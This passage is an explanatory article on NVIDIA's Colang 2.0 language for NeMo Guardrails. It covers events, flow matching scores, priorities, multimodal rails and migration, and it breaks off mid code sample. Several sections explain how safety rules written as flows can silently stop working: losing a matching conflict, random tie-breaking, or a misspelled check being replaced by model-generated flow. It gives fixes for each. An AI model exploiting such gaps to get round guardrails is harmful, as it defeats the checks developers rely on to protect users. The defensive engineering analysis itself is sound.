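# Colang 2.0: NVIDIA's redesign of the NeMo Guardrails language

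## Colang 1.0 and why NVIDIA rewrote it

Colang is a language for describing how a system built on a large language model may behave while people use it. Developers write it for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source Python library. The library's runtime interprets Colang scripts and applies their rules during a conversation. Colang 1.0 came with the library's early releases in 2023. In 2024 NVIDIA published Colang 2.0, a rewrite of both the language and the runtime. Colang 2.0 is still in beta, and the library uses Colang 1.0 by default.

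### What the library does

An application normally sends a user's message straight to a model and shows the reply. With NeMo Guardrails, the application calls the library, and the library calls the model. Developers can then add rails (short for guardrails), which are checks or rules that can block, change or steer the model's input or output.

In the library's GitHub README, NVIDIA sorts rails by when they act. Input rails apply to the user's message and can reject it or alter it, for instance by masking a name. Retrieval rails do the same to passages that the application has fetched from a document store to help the model answer. Execution rails cover the inputs and outputs of the tools the model calls, and output rails check the reply before the user sees it. Dialog rails influence how the library prompts the model and determine whether a prewritten reply replaces a generated one. NVIDIA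 believes that no other guardrail toolkit offers a way to model the dialogue itself, and it created Colang to do this.

A developer keeps all this in a folder. A YAML file names the models and lists the rails to run, Python files hold custom code, and files ending in .co hold the Colang scripts.

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the library, contrasts these programmable rails with "embedded" ones, which a model's maker trains into it. Developers can use a programmable rail with different models, change it without retraining anything, and read it to see what it does. The paper has some evidence that using both kinds blocks more harmful prompts than embedded rails alone. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of the harmful ones unaided and close to 99% with an input and an output check,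 but the checks also blocked about 2% of the helpful ones. That model is long out of date, so the figures are now only of historical interest. The paper also advises against using the toolkit as a stand-alone solution, especially for safety.

### A greeting in Colang 1.0

The runtime treats a conversation as a series of events. An event is a named record, with parameters, of something that happened or should happen. For example, when a user finishes a message, the runtime receives an event named `UtteranceUserActionFinished`. A flow is a named sequence of Colang statements that waits for events and triggers actions. An action is something the system carries out. In Colang 1.0 that meant custom code, usually a call to an outside service, while Colang 2.0 extends the term to activities such as speaking and gesturing. An intent, which NVIDIA calls a "canonical form", is a short standard description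 of what a message means.

Here is a small script, adapted from a sample in the README:

```
define user express greeting
  "Hi"
  "Good morning"

define flow greeting
  user express greeting
  bot express greeting
  bot offer help

define bot express greeting
  "Hello, and welcome."
```

The first block gives two example messages for the intent `user express greeting`. The flow in the middle defines what happens after the user's greeting, and the last block sets the wording of the bot's greeting.

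Suppose a user types "Hey, morning!", which appears nowhere in the script. The runtime first maps the message to an intent. It searches a vector database (an index that finds texts with similar meanings) for the developer's example messages closest to the new one, and puts them in a prompt. The sample prompt in Rebedea and colleagues' paper contains a description of the task, a sample conversation, the five closest examples and the current conversation, in that order. The model completes the prompt with an intent, in this case `user express greeting`. Because the model writes the intent instead of picking from a closed list, as the classifiers in older dialogue systems did, it can produce an intent that nobody defined.

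The new intent matches the greeting flow, so the runtime then reads the next step, `bot express greeting`, from that flow without asking the model. When no flow fits, the runtime asks the model to work out a suitable next step. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel system whose developer has written a flow for booking bus tickets. If a user wants a flight, the model should generate a similar flow. The developer therefore has firm control over the conversation when a flow covers the case and the model has identified the intent correctly. When no flow covers the case, control depends on the model's ability to generalise.

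The last step is to produce the reply. The script contains a wording for `bot express greeting`, which the runtime uses verbatim. It contains none for `bot offer help`, so the runtime prompts the model to write a message that fits the description. Developers can keep a bot off a topic in the same way. If the flow for political questions leads to `bot inform cannot answer`, the runtime prompts the model to write a polite refusal instead of answering the question.

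Rebedea and colleagues tested the procedure on a banking dataset with 77 intents, using up to three messages per intent, 231 in all. Each of the three steps improved performance, and good results required at least three example messages per intent. Some models, including gpt-3.5-turbo, kept producing new wordings for existing intents. Accepting a similar intent instead of requiring an exact match helped with those models.

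The procedure is also slow. Each step needs the result of the one before it, so the runtime cannot batch the calls. Rebedea and colleagues put both latency and cost at about three times those of an ordinary model call. NVIDIA dealt with some of this without changing the language. Its *Releases* page on GitHub lists, under version 0.6.0, an option to do the whole procedure in a single model call.

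### The limits NVIDIA lists

NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* begins its case for a new language with the range of systems that people were building on language models. Besides text chat, there were voice assistants, animated avatars, game characters and autonomous agents, and these had to trigger actions and follow business processes as well as produce text. NVIDIA wanted one guardrails library to serve them all, and the guide lists several ways Colang 1.0 fell short.

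The most visible limitation is that Colang 1.0 revolves around text. Its special constructs, `define user` and `define bot`, take example messages in quotation marks and have no obvious place for a gesture such as a wave. This limitation lay more in the notation than in the underlying idea. The 2023 paper already counted silence, clicks and gestures as events, and version 0.4.0 of the library had opened its interface to events of any kind, but developers lacked a natural way to write about them. NVIDIA's *What's Changed* page gives this as the reason for dropping the two constructs. In Colang 2.0, a developer can define a greeting as a flow in which the user says "hi", says "hello" or waves.

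Colang 1.0 also made each action block its flow until it finished, and developers could not start two actions in parallel. NVIDIA calls this particularly troublesome for anyone who wanted to run several input rails at once, since each check adds its own delay when they run in sequence. Scripts also could not describe parallel streams of interaction, such as an avatar that shifts its posture while it chats.

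NVIDIA has since addressed part of this complaint. In the GitHub release notes for v0.15.0, from August 2025, it announced parallel execution of rails for Colang 1.0, so developers no longer need to move to Colang 2.0 just to run input checks side by side. Parallel rails still don't give the language a way to describe two streams of behaviour, which the avatar requires.

NVIDIA also cites limited support for natural-language instructions, such as telling the model what value to extract from what the user said or how to phrase a reply. Colang 1.0 did accept instructions for bot messages from version 0.4.0 on.

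The language also had no formal description. This doesn't contradict the 2023 paper in which Rebedea and colleagues call Colang "a formal modeling language", because Colang 1.0 did have a syntax guide and a working interpreter. But without a formal description, the only definitive way to find out whether a script is valid and what it does is to run it through the interpreter, which makes it awkward to write other tools for the language.

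The Colang 1.0 runtime also lacks an explicit state object, a single piece of data that records where an interaction stands and that an application can keep between turns. The Colang 2.0 runtime returns such an object after each round of processing, and the application passes it back in the next round.

NVIDIA also states that Colang 1.0 slows down as the number of events grows, but it gives no benchmark and does not indicate how many events it takes before the slowdown is noticeable. The tripled latency in the 2023 paper does not support the claim, because it comes from chaining three model calls rather than from accumulated events. The claim is still plausible. Rebedea and colleagues describe the context of a conversation in the Colang 1.0 runtime as the sequence of all events in its history. If the runtime goes back over that history to work out where each flow stands, every event adds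 a little computation to the next turn. This would tie the slowdown to the missing state object, but NVIDIA does not explain the mechanism, and it is unclear how much the slowdown matters in an ordinary chat of a few dozen messages.

Colang was already event-driven before the redesign, although NVIDIA's descriptions of Colang 2.0 emphasize events. Rebedea and colleagues used the term for Colang 1.0 in 2023, describing a loop that takes in events and generates further events. NVIDIA says this interaction model is the core element that has stayed the same. In both versions, a user's message, a model's response, the result of an action and the triggering of a rail are all events in one stream, and the guardrails layer looks for patterns in the stream and enforces them. The versions differ in what a developer can write about those events, how many flows can act on them at once, and the rules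 for matching an event to a waiting flow.

### From alpha to a long beta

Colang 2.0 first appeared in GitHub release v0.8.0, on 28 February 2024. NVIDIA described it as a preview for early testing, with documentation to follow in version 0.9.0. The notes for release v0.8.2, a month later, were still addressed to alpha testers. In them, NVIDIA said that Colang 2.0 would replace Colang 1.0 in a future release, and that the library would support both versions until NVIDIA deprecated and removed 1.0.

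NVIDIA's *Changelog* for Colang dates the beta to 8 May 2024, and GitHub release v0.9.0, which contained it, followed on 10 May. This time NVIDIA named a target version, 0.11.0, in which it expected Colang 2.0 to leave beta and become the default. Before that, Colang 2.0 needed support for the Guardrails Library, NVIDIA's collection of ready-made rails, and for generation options, the settings that control, among other things, what an individual call logs. NVIDIA promised to add this support in versions 0.10.0 and 0.11.0.

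It missed the target. In its GitHub release list, NVIDIA (2026) dates version 0.11.0, which included the fifth beta of Colang 2.0, to 19 November 2024. A sixth beta followed on 16 January 2025. Earlier entries suggest that the language had not settled by the time NVIDIA set its deadline. According to NVIDIA, the second beta, in July 2024, fixed flow activation and a race condition (a fault that depends on the order in which operations run). The third, in September, added the keyword `deactivate` and priority levels for flows.

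The two gaps have narrowed but not closed. In its current guide, NVIDIA still lists the Guardrails Library as "not yet fully usable" from Colang 2.0 and some generation options as unsupported. NVIDIA no longer names a version for the switch there, and says only that Colang 1.0 will remain the default until the beta phase ends.

NVIDIA had planned to make Colang 2.0 the default thirteen minor versions before 0.24.1, the newest version in its *Release Notes*. The README still gives Colang 1.0 as the default, and the *Colang 2.0 Guide* still describes the new language and its runtime as a beta. NVIDIA has maintained both versions of the language. When it renamed some actions in version 0.24.0, it updated the library's flows for both Colang 1.0 and 2.x. NVIDIA announced in the spring of 2024 that it would remove Colang 1.0, but it has not done so. IORails, the engine it introduced in March 2026,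 runs its checks without the Colang runtime.

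## How Colang 2.0 matches events and settles conflicts between flows

A Colang 2.0 script usually has many flows waiting at the same time. The runtime processes events one by one and advances the flows that were waiting for each. If those flows then call for different actions, only one action runs. A developer who writes a safety rule as a flow needs to know this process because some of its steps can disable the rule.

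### How an event finds its flows

A script publishes an event to the shared stream with `send` and waits for one with `match`, as NVIDIA's *Event Generation & Matching* explains. When an event arrives, the runtime compares it with every active `match` statement. A statement becomes active when its flow reaches it. The match succeeds if the event has the right name and the expected value for every parameter the statement mentions. Otherwise the statement keeps waiting.

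All matching flows then advance together, each to the next statement that has to wait, and they can generate new events on the way. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.colang.v2_x.runtime.runtime*, a page of the library's API reference, the runtime handles events in the order they arrive and adds new ones to the end of the queue. However, it handles internal events, including the start, finish and failure of flows, before the next external event.

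A `match` statement doesn't have to specify all of an event's parameters. `match Event2(param="a")` also matches an event that has a second parameter. NVIDIA calls this a partial match. Similarly, a statement with the list `["a","b"]` matches `["a","b","c"]` but not `["b","a"]`. A regular expression matches if the pattern occurs anywhere in the value.

This leniency is useful in rules that block actions, but it can make rules that permit actions approve too much. A flow that approves a payment when the list of recipients is `["Alice"]` would also approve one to `["Alice","Bob"]`. A flow that waits for `regex("yes")` as confirmation would accept "yesterday".

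Developers can combine events with `and` and `or`. An `and` group matches once both events have arrived, in either order, and an `or` group matches as soon as one has. Without brackets, `or` binds more tightly than `and`, which is the reverse of Python. After `send`, however, `and` sends both events in sequence, while `or` sends one of them at random.

If no statement matches an event, the runtime generates an `UnhandledEvent`, which scripts can also wait for. NVIDIA's *Fundamental Core Flows* documents a ready-made flow, `user said something unexpected`, which advances only when no other active statement matches what the user said. A developer could use it for a default refusal.

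### Send, start, await and activate

`send` publishes a single event. An action such as speaking takes time, so it has several events, which mark when it starts and finishes. `start` begins an action and lets the flow continue immediately, while `await` begins an action and pauses the flow until the action's `Finished` event arrives. According to NVIDIA's *Working with Actions*, `await` is the default, so a line containing only an action starts it and waits for it to finish.

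Both keywords also work on flows. A started flow immediately runs up to its first waiting statement. NVIDIA's *Defining Flows* breaks `await` into three internal steps: send a `StartFlow` event, match the `FlowStarted` event that follows, then match `FlowFinished`. The last step explains how failures spread from one flow to another.

Actions never fail in Colang's sense. They always finish, even if something stopped them, and the `Finished` event records the outcome in separate parameters, `is_success` and `was_stopped`. A plain `await` doesn't specify those parameters, so by the rule for partial matches it matches an unsuccessful finish as readily as a successful one. A flow that awaits a Python safety check should therefore look at the result before it continues.

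When `await` joins two actions with `or`, it starts only one of them, at random. A developer who joins two safety checks this way, expecting both to run and the faster one to count, would get only one check per message. To run both and continue after the first finishes, the developer has to `start` them with `and`, then `match` either `Finished` event.

`activate` starts a flow and restarts it whenever it ends, whether it finished or failed. It is used for standing rules, since a flow begun with `start` or `await` runs only once. Activating the same flow twice with the same parameters doesn't create a second copy. If an activated flow has nothing to wait for, the runtime runs it once and leaves it active, which avoids an endless loop.

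An activated flow can still miss events, because by default it restarts only when it ends. NVIDIA's *More on Flows* gives an example of a flow that answers "Hi", then waits for "Bye". If the user says "Hi" again before "Bye", nothing happens, because the flow has moved on to its second step. A developer can fix this by placing the label `start_new_flow_instance` after the first match. When the flow reaches the label, the runtime starts a new copy of the flow while the old one continues. Without this label, a rule that issues a warning and waits for an apology would ignore a second offence committed before the apology.

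### The main flow and the lifetime of its children

Colang 1.0 scripts had no clear entry point, but Colang 2.0 scripts start from a flow called `main`. In NVIDIA's design, `main` activates all the other flows the script uses. Like an activated flow, `main` restarts when it ends, so many of NVIDIA's examples finish it with `wait indefinitely` or a `match` for a restart event.

A flow that starts another flow becomes its parent. When the parent finishes, fails or stops, the runtime stops every flow and action still running under it. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a greeting flow starts a two-second speech and a five-second wave but waits only for the speech, so the wave is stopped before it completes. If two flows share one action, the runtime stops the action only when both flows have ended.

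This keeps stray actions from piling up, but it also means a safety rule lasts only as long as the flow that activated it. NVIDIA recommends activating a flow where a script needs it instead of once at the beginning. That is sensible for dialogue, but a rule that should hold for the whole conversation belongs in `main`, because a rule activated inside a booking flow normally disappears when the booking ends. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.colang.v2_x.runtime.statemachine* mentions a count of references to each activated flow, which suggests that a rule activated by two flows lasts until both have ended.

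### When two flows call for different actions

Suppose two flows both react to the same message. If they trigger the same action with the same parameters, the runtime merges the two: the bot says "Goodbye" once, and both flows continue. If they trigger different actions, they compete, and by default only one action happens. The flow that loses fails. (Developers can exempt flows by putting them in separate interaction loops, the groups within which actions compete.)

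When flows conflict, the one with the more specific match takes priority. The runtime gives each match a matching score above 0 and up to 1. A statement that mentions all the event's parameters scores 1.0, and the runtime multiplies the score by 0.9 for each parameter the statement leaves out. A statement that names two of an event's five parameters therefore scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

A single message usually sets off a chain of matches, because flows wait for other flows. Here is a version of NVIDIA's example with new names:

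```
flow user said something
  match UtteranceUserActionFinished()

flow user said $text
  match UtteranceUserActionFinished(final_transcript=$text)

flow exact greeting
  user said "Hi"
  bot say "Hello"

flow any message
  user said something
  bot say "Noted"

flow main
  activate exact greeting
  activate any message
```

The first two flows do the listening, and the next two use them. `bot say`, which the script leaves out, starts the speaking action. When the user says "Hi", an event arrives whose one parameter, `final_transcript`, holds the text. Three matches then follow on each side:

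1. Both listening flows match the event. `user said` names the parameter and scores 1.0, while `user said something` leaves it out and scores 0.9.
2. Both listening flows finish, and their `FlowFinished` events match what `exact greeting` and `any message` are waiting for. Both score 1.0.
3. Both of those flows ask for `bot say`, and the two `StartFlow` events match at 1.0.

The chains end in two different utterances, so they conflict. The runtime compares the scores from left to right and stops at the first difference. Here the first pair differs (1.0 against 0.9), so the bot says "Hello" and `any message` fails. Because `main` activated `any message`, the flow restarts and waits for the next message.

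Only the matches that led directly to the conflicting actions count. Exact matches earlier in the conversation don't help a flow whose latest match is looser than the competing flow's.

Real utterance events also carry an identifier and perhaps other parameters. Under the stated rule, each parameter that neither statement names would lower both first scores by the same factor, so the order would not change.

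### What a priority changes

A developer can shift the result with a `priority` statement, which takes a value between 0.0 and 1.0. The runtime multiplies every match in that flow by the value. Applied to the example, the rule gives these results:

| Change to the script | `exact greeting` | `any message` | Reply to "Hi" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | "Hello" |
| `priority 0.8` in `user said` | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | "Noted" |
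| `priority 0.8` in `exact greeting` | 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | "Hello" |
| `regex(".*")` as the text in `user said something` | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | Random |

With the priority inside `user said`, 0.8 is below 0.9 and the result reverses. Putting the same line in `exact greeting` has no effect, because it lowers only the second score and the first pair of scores already decides the result.

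`user said` probably doesn't inherit the priority of the flow that calls it, though the result would be different if it did. In NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.colang.v2_x.runtime.flows*, each running flow has its own `priority` field, with a default of 1.0, and a separate field for its parent. The scoring function in the state-machine reference takes a priority as input, but no documented step passes one from parent to child. These pages list fields and function signatures rather than code, so they don't rule out inheritance.

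Another drawback of setting the priority low down is that every flow waiting for an exact phrase calls `user said`, so lowering the priority there demotes them all. In the sample output in NVIDIA's *Development and Debugging*, the library's `user said` calls a helper flow, `_user_said`, to do the matching. Anyone who overrides `user said` to add a priority but keeps the helper is probably changing the second score again.

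A priority can only lower a score, so a developer can't boost a safety rule, only lower the scores of the flows that compete with it. This matters because safety rules tend to be general, and general statements score low. For example, one flow might react to any message by starting an identity check, while another reacts to "delete my account" by calling a deletion tool. Both match, but their actions differ and the deletion flow has the better score, so the identity check flow would fail before the check began.

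NVIDIA's ready-made input rails avoid this contest. In NVIDIA's *Guardrail Flows*, `run input rails` checks what the user said before the message gets any further processing, so the check doesn't have to outscore the dialogue flows. NVIDIA's *Input Rails* has developers import the `guardrails` module and define a flow named `input rails`, along these lines:

```
flow input rails $input_text
  $ok = await check message $input_text
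  if not $ok
    bot say "I can't help with that."
    abort
```

A check that must see every message is much safer here than in a flow that waits for `user said something`.

### Ties

If the scores are equal throughout, the runtime picks an action at random. NVIDIA's workaround for a loose match that keeps losing is to fill in the missing parameter with a regular expression that accepts any text. This raises the score from 0.9 to 1.0, which only ties the two matches, so the bot in the example now answers "Hi" sometimes with "Hello" and sometimes with "Noted".

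NVIDIA's guide says in two places that equal scores lead to a random choice, and elsewhere that definition order currently makes no difference. The API reference lists "definition order of flow" among the factors in the score, which would give ties a fixed winner, but it also shows the runtime taking a random seed from the clock. It seems safest to assume that ties are settled at random and that the result can change between runs.

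Suppose one developer writes a flow that refuses a request, and a colleague writes one that answers the same phrase. The bot will refuse some of the time, and a single test could easily miss the problem. Here a priority in the higher flow does help. If the answering flow has a priority of 0.8, the first scores tie at 1.0, but the second scores are 1.0 for the refusal and 0.8 for the answer, so the bot always refuses.

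### How a failure spreads

Losing a conflict is one of several ways a flow can fail. A flow also fails if it reaches an `abort` statement, if another flow stops it through an internal event, or if it is waiting for something that can no longer happen. A child flow's failure can therefore make its parent fail too, because a parent that awaits a child is waiting for the child's `FlowFinished` event, which a failed child never produces.

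NVIDIA illustrates this with three flows. Pattern a only awaits pattern b, which answers any message with "Hi". Pattern c answers "Hello" with "Hello". When the user says "Hello", b and c conflict, and b loses because its match is less specific. Pattern a then fails too, although it had no action of its own in the conflict.

The effect of this on a safety rule depends on what comes after the `await`. If a flow awaits a check and then issues a refund, a failed check prevents the refund, so the rule fails safely. But if a flow awaits an abuse detector and then ends the conversation, the conversation continues when the detector fails. The rule then has no effect, and no error message appears. The `abort` in an input rail deliberately uses the same mechanism to make the rail fail, so a flow that was awaiting the rail cannot continue as if the message had passed.

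Developers can keep a child flow's failure from making its parent fail in two ways. The parent can use `start` instead of `await`, but then it doesn't wait for the child's result, so `start` is poorly suited to a check. The `when` and `else` construct in NVIDIA's *Flow control* works better. `when` awaits the child and runs one block if the child finishes, and `else` runs another if it fails. If the refusal is in the `else` block, a check that loses a conflict leads to a refusal.

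If a script calls a flow that doesn't exist, perhaps because its name is misspelled, the runtime generates a `StartFlow` event that nothing matches, and by default it reports nothing. A flow awaiting the missing one can then wait forever. The standard library has a flow, `notification of undefined flow start`, that catches such calls, and another that reports runtime errors, which otherwise tend to leave the bot silent. During a test conversation, the command `!tree` prints all active flows under their parents and marks those that a parent is waiting for. This is the quickest way to check that a safety rule is still running.

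## Multimodal interaction, language-model calls and agents in Colang 2.0

The rules for matching events are the same for text and other modalities. A flow can wait for a nod just as it waits for a typed message, provided another program detects the nod on camera and reports it as an event.

### A yes by voice or by thumb

Developers can write one intent that accepts either form of agreement. This is a shortened version of an example from NVIDIA:

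```
flow user expressed confirmation
  user said "yes"
    or user gestured "Thumbs up"
```

`user gestured` works like `user said`, but waits for a `GestureUserActionFinished` event, here with the gesture "Thumbs up". Either answer finishes the flow, so a flow awaiting the confirmation doesn't need to handle them separately. The alternatives must be in a single statement, because the runtime doesn't treat a flow with several statements as an intent.

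The bot's behaviour follows the same pattern. Speaking is an `UtteranceBotAction` and gesturing is a `GestureBotAction`, and a flow can use `start` and `await` with either. The standard library's `avatars` module adds ready-made flows. NVIDIA's *Interactive Avatar Modality Flows* lists flows that wait until a user appears on camera or interrupts the bot, flows that show forms on a screen, and a set that manages the bot's listening, talking, thinking and idle postures.

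Developers can try this without an avatar by typing an event into the command-line chat, such as `/GestureUserActionFinished(gesture="Thumbs up")`, as NVIDIA's *Multimodal Rails* demonstrates. This tests the script but not the vision system, which must label the gesture with the name used in the script.

### UMIM, the event standard

The speech and gesture events come from Unified Multimodal Interaction Management (UMIM), NVIDIA's standard for connecting the part of a system that makes decisions to the parts that sense and act. NVIDIA's *Architectural Pattern* divides the work among three components. A sensor server turns camera and microphone input into events. An interaction manager, here the Colang runtime, reads those events and chooses actions. An action server carries out the actions and reports their progress. The interaction manager shares no state with the rest of the system and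 communicates with it only through events.

This separation should let a developer keep the same script when the hardware or the avatar software changes. An avatar might wave where a chatbot shows an emoji. However, while NVIDIA's *Motion* allows free-text descriptions of gestures, a system that supports bot gestures only has to understand `affirm`, `negate` and `attract`. Smiling is in the minimum set for a separate action, `FacialGestureBotAction`, so a script that requests a smile through `bot gesture`, as one of NVIDIA's examples does, isn't guaranteed to work on every system that supports bot gestures.

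Gestures end by themselves, while postures last until the manager stops them. If the avatar is in an "attentive" posture and a flow starts a "listening" one, the new posture overrides the old. When the flow ends, the runtime stops any of its actions that are still running, including the listening posture, so the avatar becomes attentive again.

According to NVIDIA's *Modalities*, a new utterance replaces the one in progress, which doesn't resume afterward. Actions in different modalities, such as speech and gesture, run independently.

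### A bot that smiles while it says "Hi"

Although UMIM treats speech and gesture as independent, Colang by default makes any two different actions compete if separate flows trigger them at the same time. NVIDIA illustrates the problem and its solution with a bot that smiles as it answers a greeting. Here is a shorter version, without the imports:

```
flow main
  activate smiling at greetings
  while True
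    when user said "Hi"
      bot say "Hi"

@loop("gestures")
flow smiling at greetings
  user said "Hi"
  bot gesture "smile"
```

If the developer leaves out the `@loop` line, both flows belong to the same interaction loop and react to the same message. Their matches are equally exact, so Colang picks one at random, and the bot either says "Hi" without smiling or smiles without speaking.

With the `@loop` line, the smile belongs to a loop called "gestures". The runtime checks for conflicts only within a loop, so the bot smiles and speaks at the same time. A flow without its own `@loop` line inherits its parent's loop, so a developer can put a group of reactions into a second loop by marking the flow that activates them. The special name `"NEW"` creates a new loop for each call.

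A single flow can join `bot say` and `bot gesture` with `and`, so it does not need a second loop. A second loop is useful when separate flows control the speech and the body language, perhaps because different people wrote them.

Developers can also give a loop a priority, as in `@loop("gestures", priority=1)`. This is separate from the `priority` statement, which lowers matching scores. A loop's priority is an integer that defaults to 0, and loops with higher priority advance first. If priorities are equal, flows in different loops advance in the order the script started them. The order matters when one flow sets a global variable that a flow in another loop reads, but the bot still both smiles and speaks whichever loop advances first.

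A safety rule that keeps losing conflicts is better placed in an input rail than in its own loop. In its own loop, the refusal would always run, but so would the answer it was supposed to prevent. On a system that follows UMIM's rule for speech, whichever utterance came second would cut off the first.

### Image checks

NVIDIA also uses "multimodal" for safety checks on images, which have little to do with modelling voice and gesture. The getting-started guides in its documentation for version 0.12.0 don't cover these checks, which suggests that NVIDIA added them after the Colang redesign.

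NVIDIA's *Add Multimodal Content Safety Using a Vision Model* shows how an input rail can check text and images together. Before the main model answers, the rail sends the user's text and image to a vision model, along with a list of unsafe categories. The vision model replies "safe" or "unsafe" and names any categories that the message violates. The tutorial tests this with a picture of a handgun. In the safe request, the user asks about the colour of the surface under the gun. In the unsafe one, the user asks how to use "the item in the photo" to get a higher salary without working hard. That question is a threat only in combination with the picture, so a text-only check could miss it.

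According to NVIDIA's *Multimodal Data with NeMo Guardrails*, the library supports multimodal checks only as input and output rails. The tutorial doesn't name a Colang version and its configuration doesn't set one, so it runs on the default, Colang 1.0. It doesn't confirm that the checks work with Colang 2.0. Some of NVIDIA's ready-made rails still don't, so developers should test the checks with 2.0 before relying on them.

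### Leaving unmatched messages to the model

Colang 2.0 can run without a language model. In Colang 1.0, defining a user intent was enough to bring the model in, but in Colang 2.0 the script has to call it explicitly. The broadest way is to activate `llm continuation`:

```
flow main
  activate llm continuation
  activate refusing politics

flow refusing politics
  user asked political question
  bot say "Sorry, I don't discuss politics."

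flow user asked political question
  user said "who is the best president"
```

If a user types "who is the best president", the text matches exactly, so the runtime doesn't need the model to identify the intent. For "what party should I vote for", the runtime calls the model to check whether the message fits an intent that a flow is waiting for. NVIDIA's *LLM Flows*, a reference page for the standard library, has a similar script in which this question gets the scripted refusal. "Tell me a joke" fits no intent, so the model writes the reply.

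The script sets the refusal's wording and requires that refusal after a political question. The model decides which unlisted messages count as political and can answer all others, so it may also answer a political question that it misclassifies.

`llm continuation` also handles calls to undefined flows. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a script calls the undefined flow `bot ask about hobbies`, and the model generates a flow that asks "What are your hobbies?" This is convenient in casual dialogue, but if a developer misspells the name of a safety check, the model would presumably generate a replacement and the real check would never run.

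Developers can avoid this by activating only the flows that match messages to intents. A sample in NVIDIA's *Make use of Large Language Models (LLM)* does so and answers every unmatched message with "Thanks for sharing!" The model matches "hallo" to a greeting, but all the replies are written in the script.

The bot in NVIDIA's *Interaction Loop* has scripted replies to greetings and goodbyes, offers help after 12 seconds of silence, and uses the language model to answer anything else. The loop in the title is an ordinary `while` loop, unrelated to `@loop`.

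### The generation operator

For a narrower task, a script can use the generation operator, written `...`, to have the model fill in one value. This example follows NVIDIA's *Extract User-provided Values*:

```
flow greeting by name
  user provided name
  $name = ..."The user's name, as a single string."
  bot say "Hello, {$name}!"
```

The script determines when the model is called and every word of the greeting except the name. The same operator can turn an order into a list of products or summarise a conversation. NVIDIA warns that developers have no explicit control over the format of the result, and suggests precise instructions and a type check such as `is_str()`. But a type check doesn't cover content, so if a user gives an insult as a name, the value still passes as a string and the bot may repeat it.

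The `...` operator can also produce a whole message. In NVIDIA's *Bot Message Instructions*, a flow contains an instruction to respond very formally, followed by `bot say ...`. The script determines when the bot speaks, and the model writes the message.

### Flows written as instructions

On a line by itself, `...` tells the runtime to generate the rest of the flow from a description at the top. NVIDIA's *LLM Flows*, a tutorial with the same title as the reference page, uses this for an assistant that talks only about cars. A version for gardening could look like this:

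```
flow main
  """You answer questions about gardening.
  Politely decline to talk about anything else.
  Last question: "{{ question }}"
  Use this format:
  bot say "<<the response>>"
  """
  $question = await user said something
  ...
```

The gardening script only waits for a message, stores it and passes the description to the model, which writes the next piece of Colang. The restriction to gardening and the output format are instructions to the model, and the script does not enforce them. The politics script can also fail, because the model might not recognise a political question, but once it does, the code makes the bot refuse. In the gardening script, the model has to both recognise an off-topic question and choose to refuse it.

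### What exists for agents and retrieval

NVIDIA wanted Colang 2.0 to suit autonomous agents as well as avatars. Its *Overview* describes three common ways of getting a language model to act: running code the model generates, parsing replies that follow a template, and function calling, in which the model names a tool and supplies the inputs. NVIDIA argues that a guardrails toolkit should support all three, as well as retrieval.

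The language has many of the pieces for this. A developer could combine features already described into a simple refund agent:

```
flow handling refunds
  user asked for refund
  $order = ..."The order number, as a string."
  bot say "Shall I refund order {$order}?"
  user expressed confirmation
  await IssueRefundAction(order=$order)
```

Here the model finds the order number, and the script requires a "yes" or a thumbs-up before the custom Python action issues the refund. But if the user answers "no", the flow keeps waiting, and a "yes" to a later question would trigger the refund. The developer could cancel the request instead by using a `when` block with a second branch for any other reply.

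NVIDIA gives little guidance on such agents. At the end of its introductory tutorials, it promised that version 0.10.0 would add examples for retrieval and agents. Version 0.10.0 added support for ready-made rails to Colang 2.0, but the promise of examples still appears in documentation with a 2026 copyright date. That documentation lists six introductory tutorials for Colang 2.0, none of them about retrieval or agents. The retrieval tutorial is in the Colang 1.0 guide. For agents, there are pages on connecting the library to two outside frameworks, LangChain and LangGraph. IORails can also check tool calls, but without using Colang.

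### ACE moves to another framework

The most natural place to use the multimodal features was ACE, NVIDIA's platform for avatars and game characters. NVIDIA added Colang 2.0 to ACE Agent, the platform's toolkit for conversational bots, in release 4.0.0. In release 4.1.0, NVIDIA moved the toolkit to the Colang 2.0 beta and said it would deprecate Colang 1.0 from the next release. NVIDIA's software catalogue page for the component that runs Colang, *ACE Agent Chat Engine*, still lists 4.1.0 as the latest version, last updated on 7 November 2024.

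ACE also includes Tokkio, a reference design for digital humans. Its 4.1 generation used Colang 2.0 much as NVIDIA had intended. NVIDIA's *UMIM Action Server for Tokkio* describes a service that translated between UMIM events and Tokkio's own components. The service covered NVIDIA's standard actions for gestures, postures, facial expressions and on-screen forms, as well as events for a user's presence and attention.

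NVIDIA then changed the design in *Tokkio 5.0 Beta*, which introduces a new orchestrator, ACE Controller, that uses the open-source Python framework Pipecat. The beta also temporarily dropped the vision pipeline. The general release, described in NVIDIA's *Tokkio 5.0 GA*, keeps the new architecture. Neither set of release notes mentions Colang or UMIM, and neither does NVIDIA's (2026) announcement of ACE's new toolkit for game characters, which is written in C and C++ and has its own interfaces for agents and retrieval.

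ACE appears to have dropped Colang from its current avatar design, although NVIDIA doesn't say so in these documents. ACE's site has a copy of the Colang 2.0 manual, but this isn't evidence of continued use because the copy still lists limitations that NVIDIA planned to fix in version 0.10.0.

Colang 2.0 has drawn some interest outside NVIDIA. The online learning platform CodeSignal covers the language's variables and generation operator in its lesson *Introducing Variables and Natural Language Description*. Neither this lesson nor NVIDIA's tutorials evaluate how well the language works in a deployed system. The tutorials offer short sample chats without success rates, and the measurements in the 2023 paper are for Colang 1.0.

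## Moving from Colang 1.0: conversion, reported problems and engine support

To move an existing bot to Colang 2.0, a developer has to rewrite its scripts, because the new version no longer accepts `define` and several other parts of the old syntax. NVIDIA's `nemoguardrails convert` command does much of the rewriting. But Colang 2.0 has different defaults, so a converted script can load without errors and still behave differently. The conversion can also change which of the library's two engines runs the bot.

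### A greeting converted by hand

This Colang 1.0 script greets users by name. `get_user_name` stands for a custom Python function that looks the name up.

```
define user express greeting
  "Hi"
  "Good morning"

define flow
  user express greeting
  $name = execute get_user_name
  bot express greeting

define bot express greeting
  "Hello, $name!"
```

Here is a Colang 2.0 version written by hand:

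```
import core
import llm

flow user expressed greeting
  user said "Hi"
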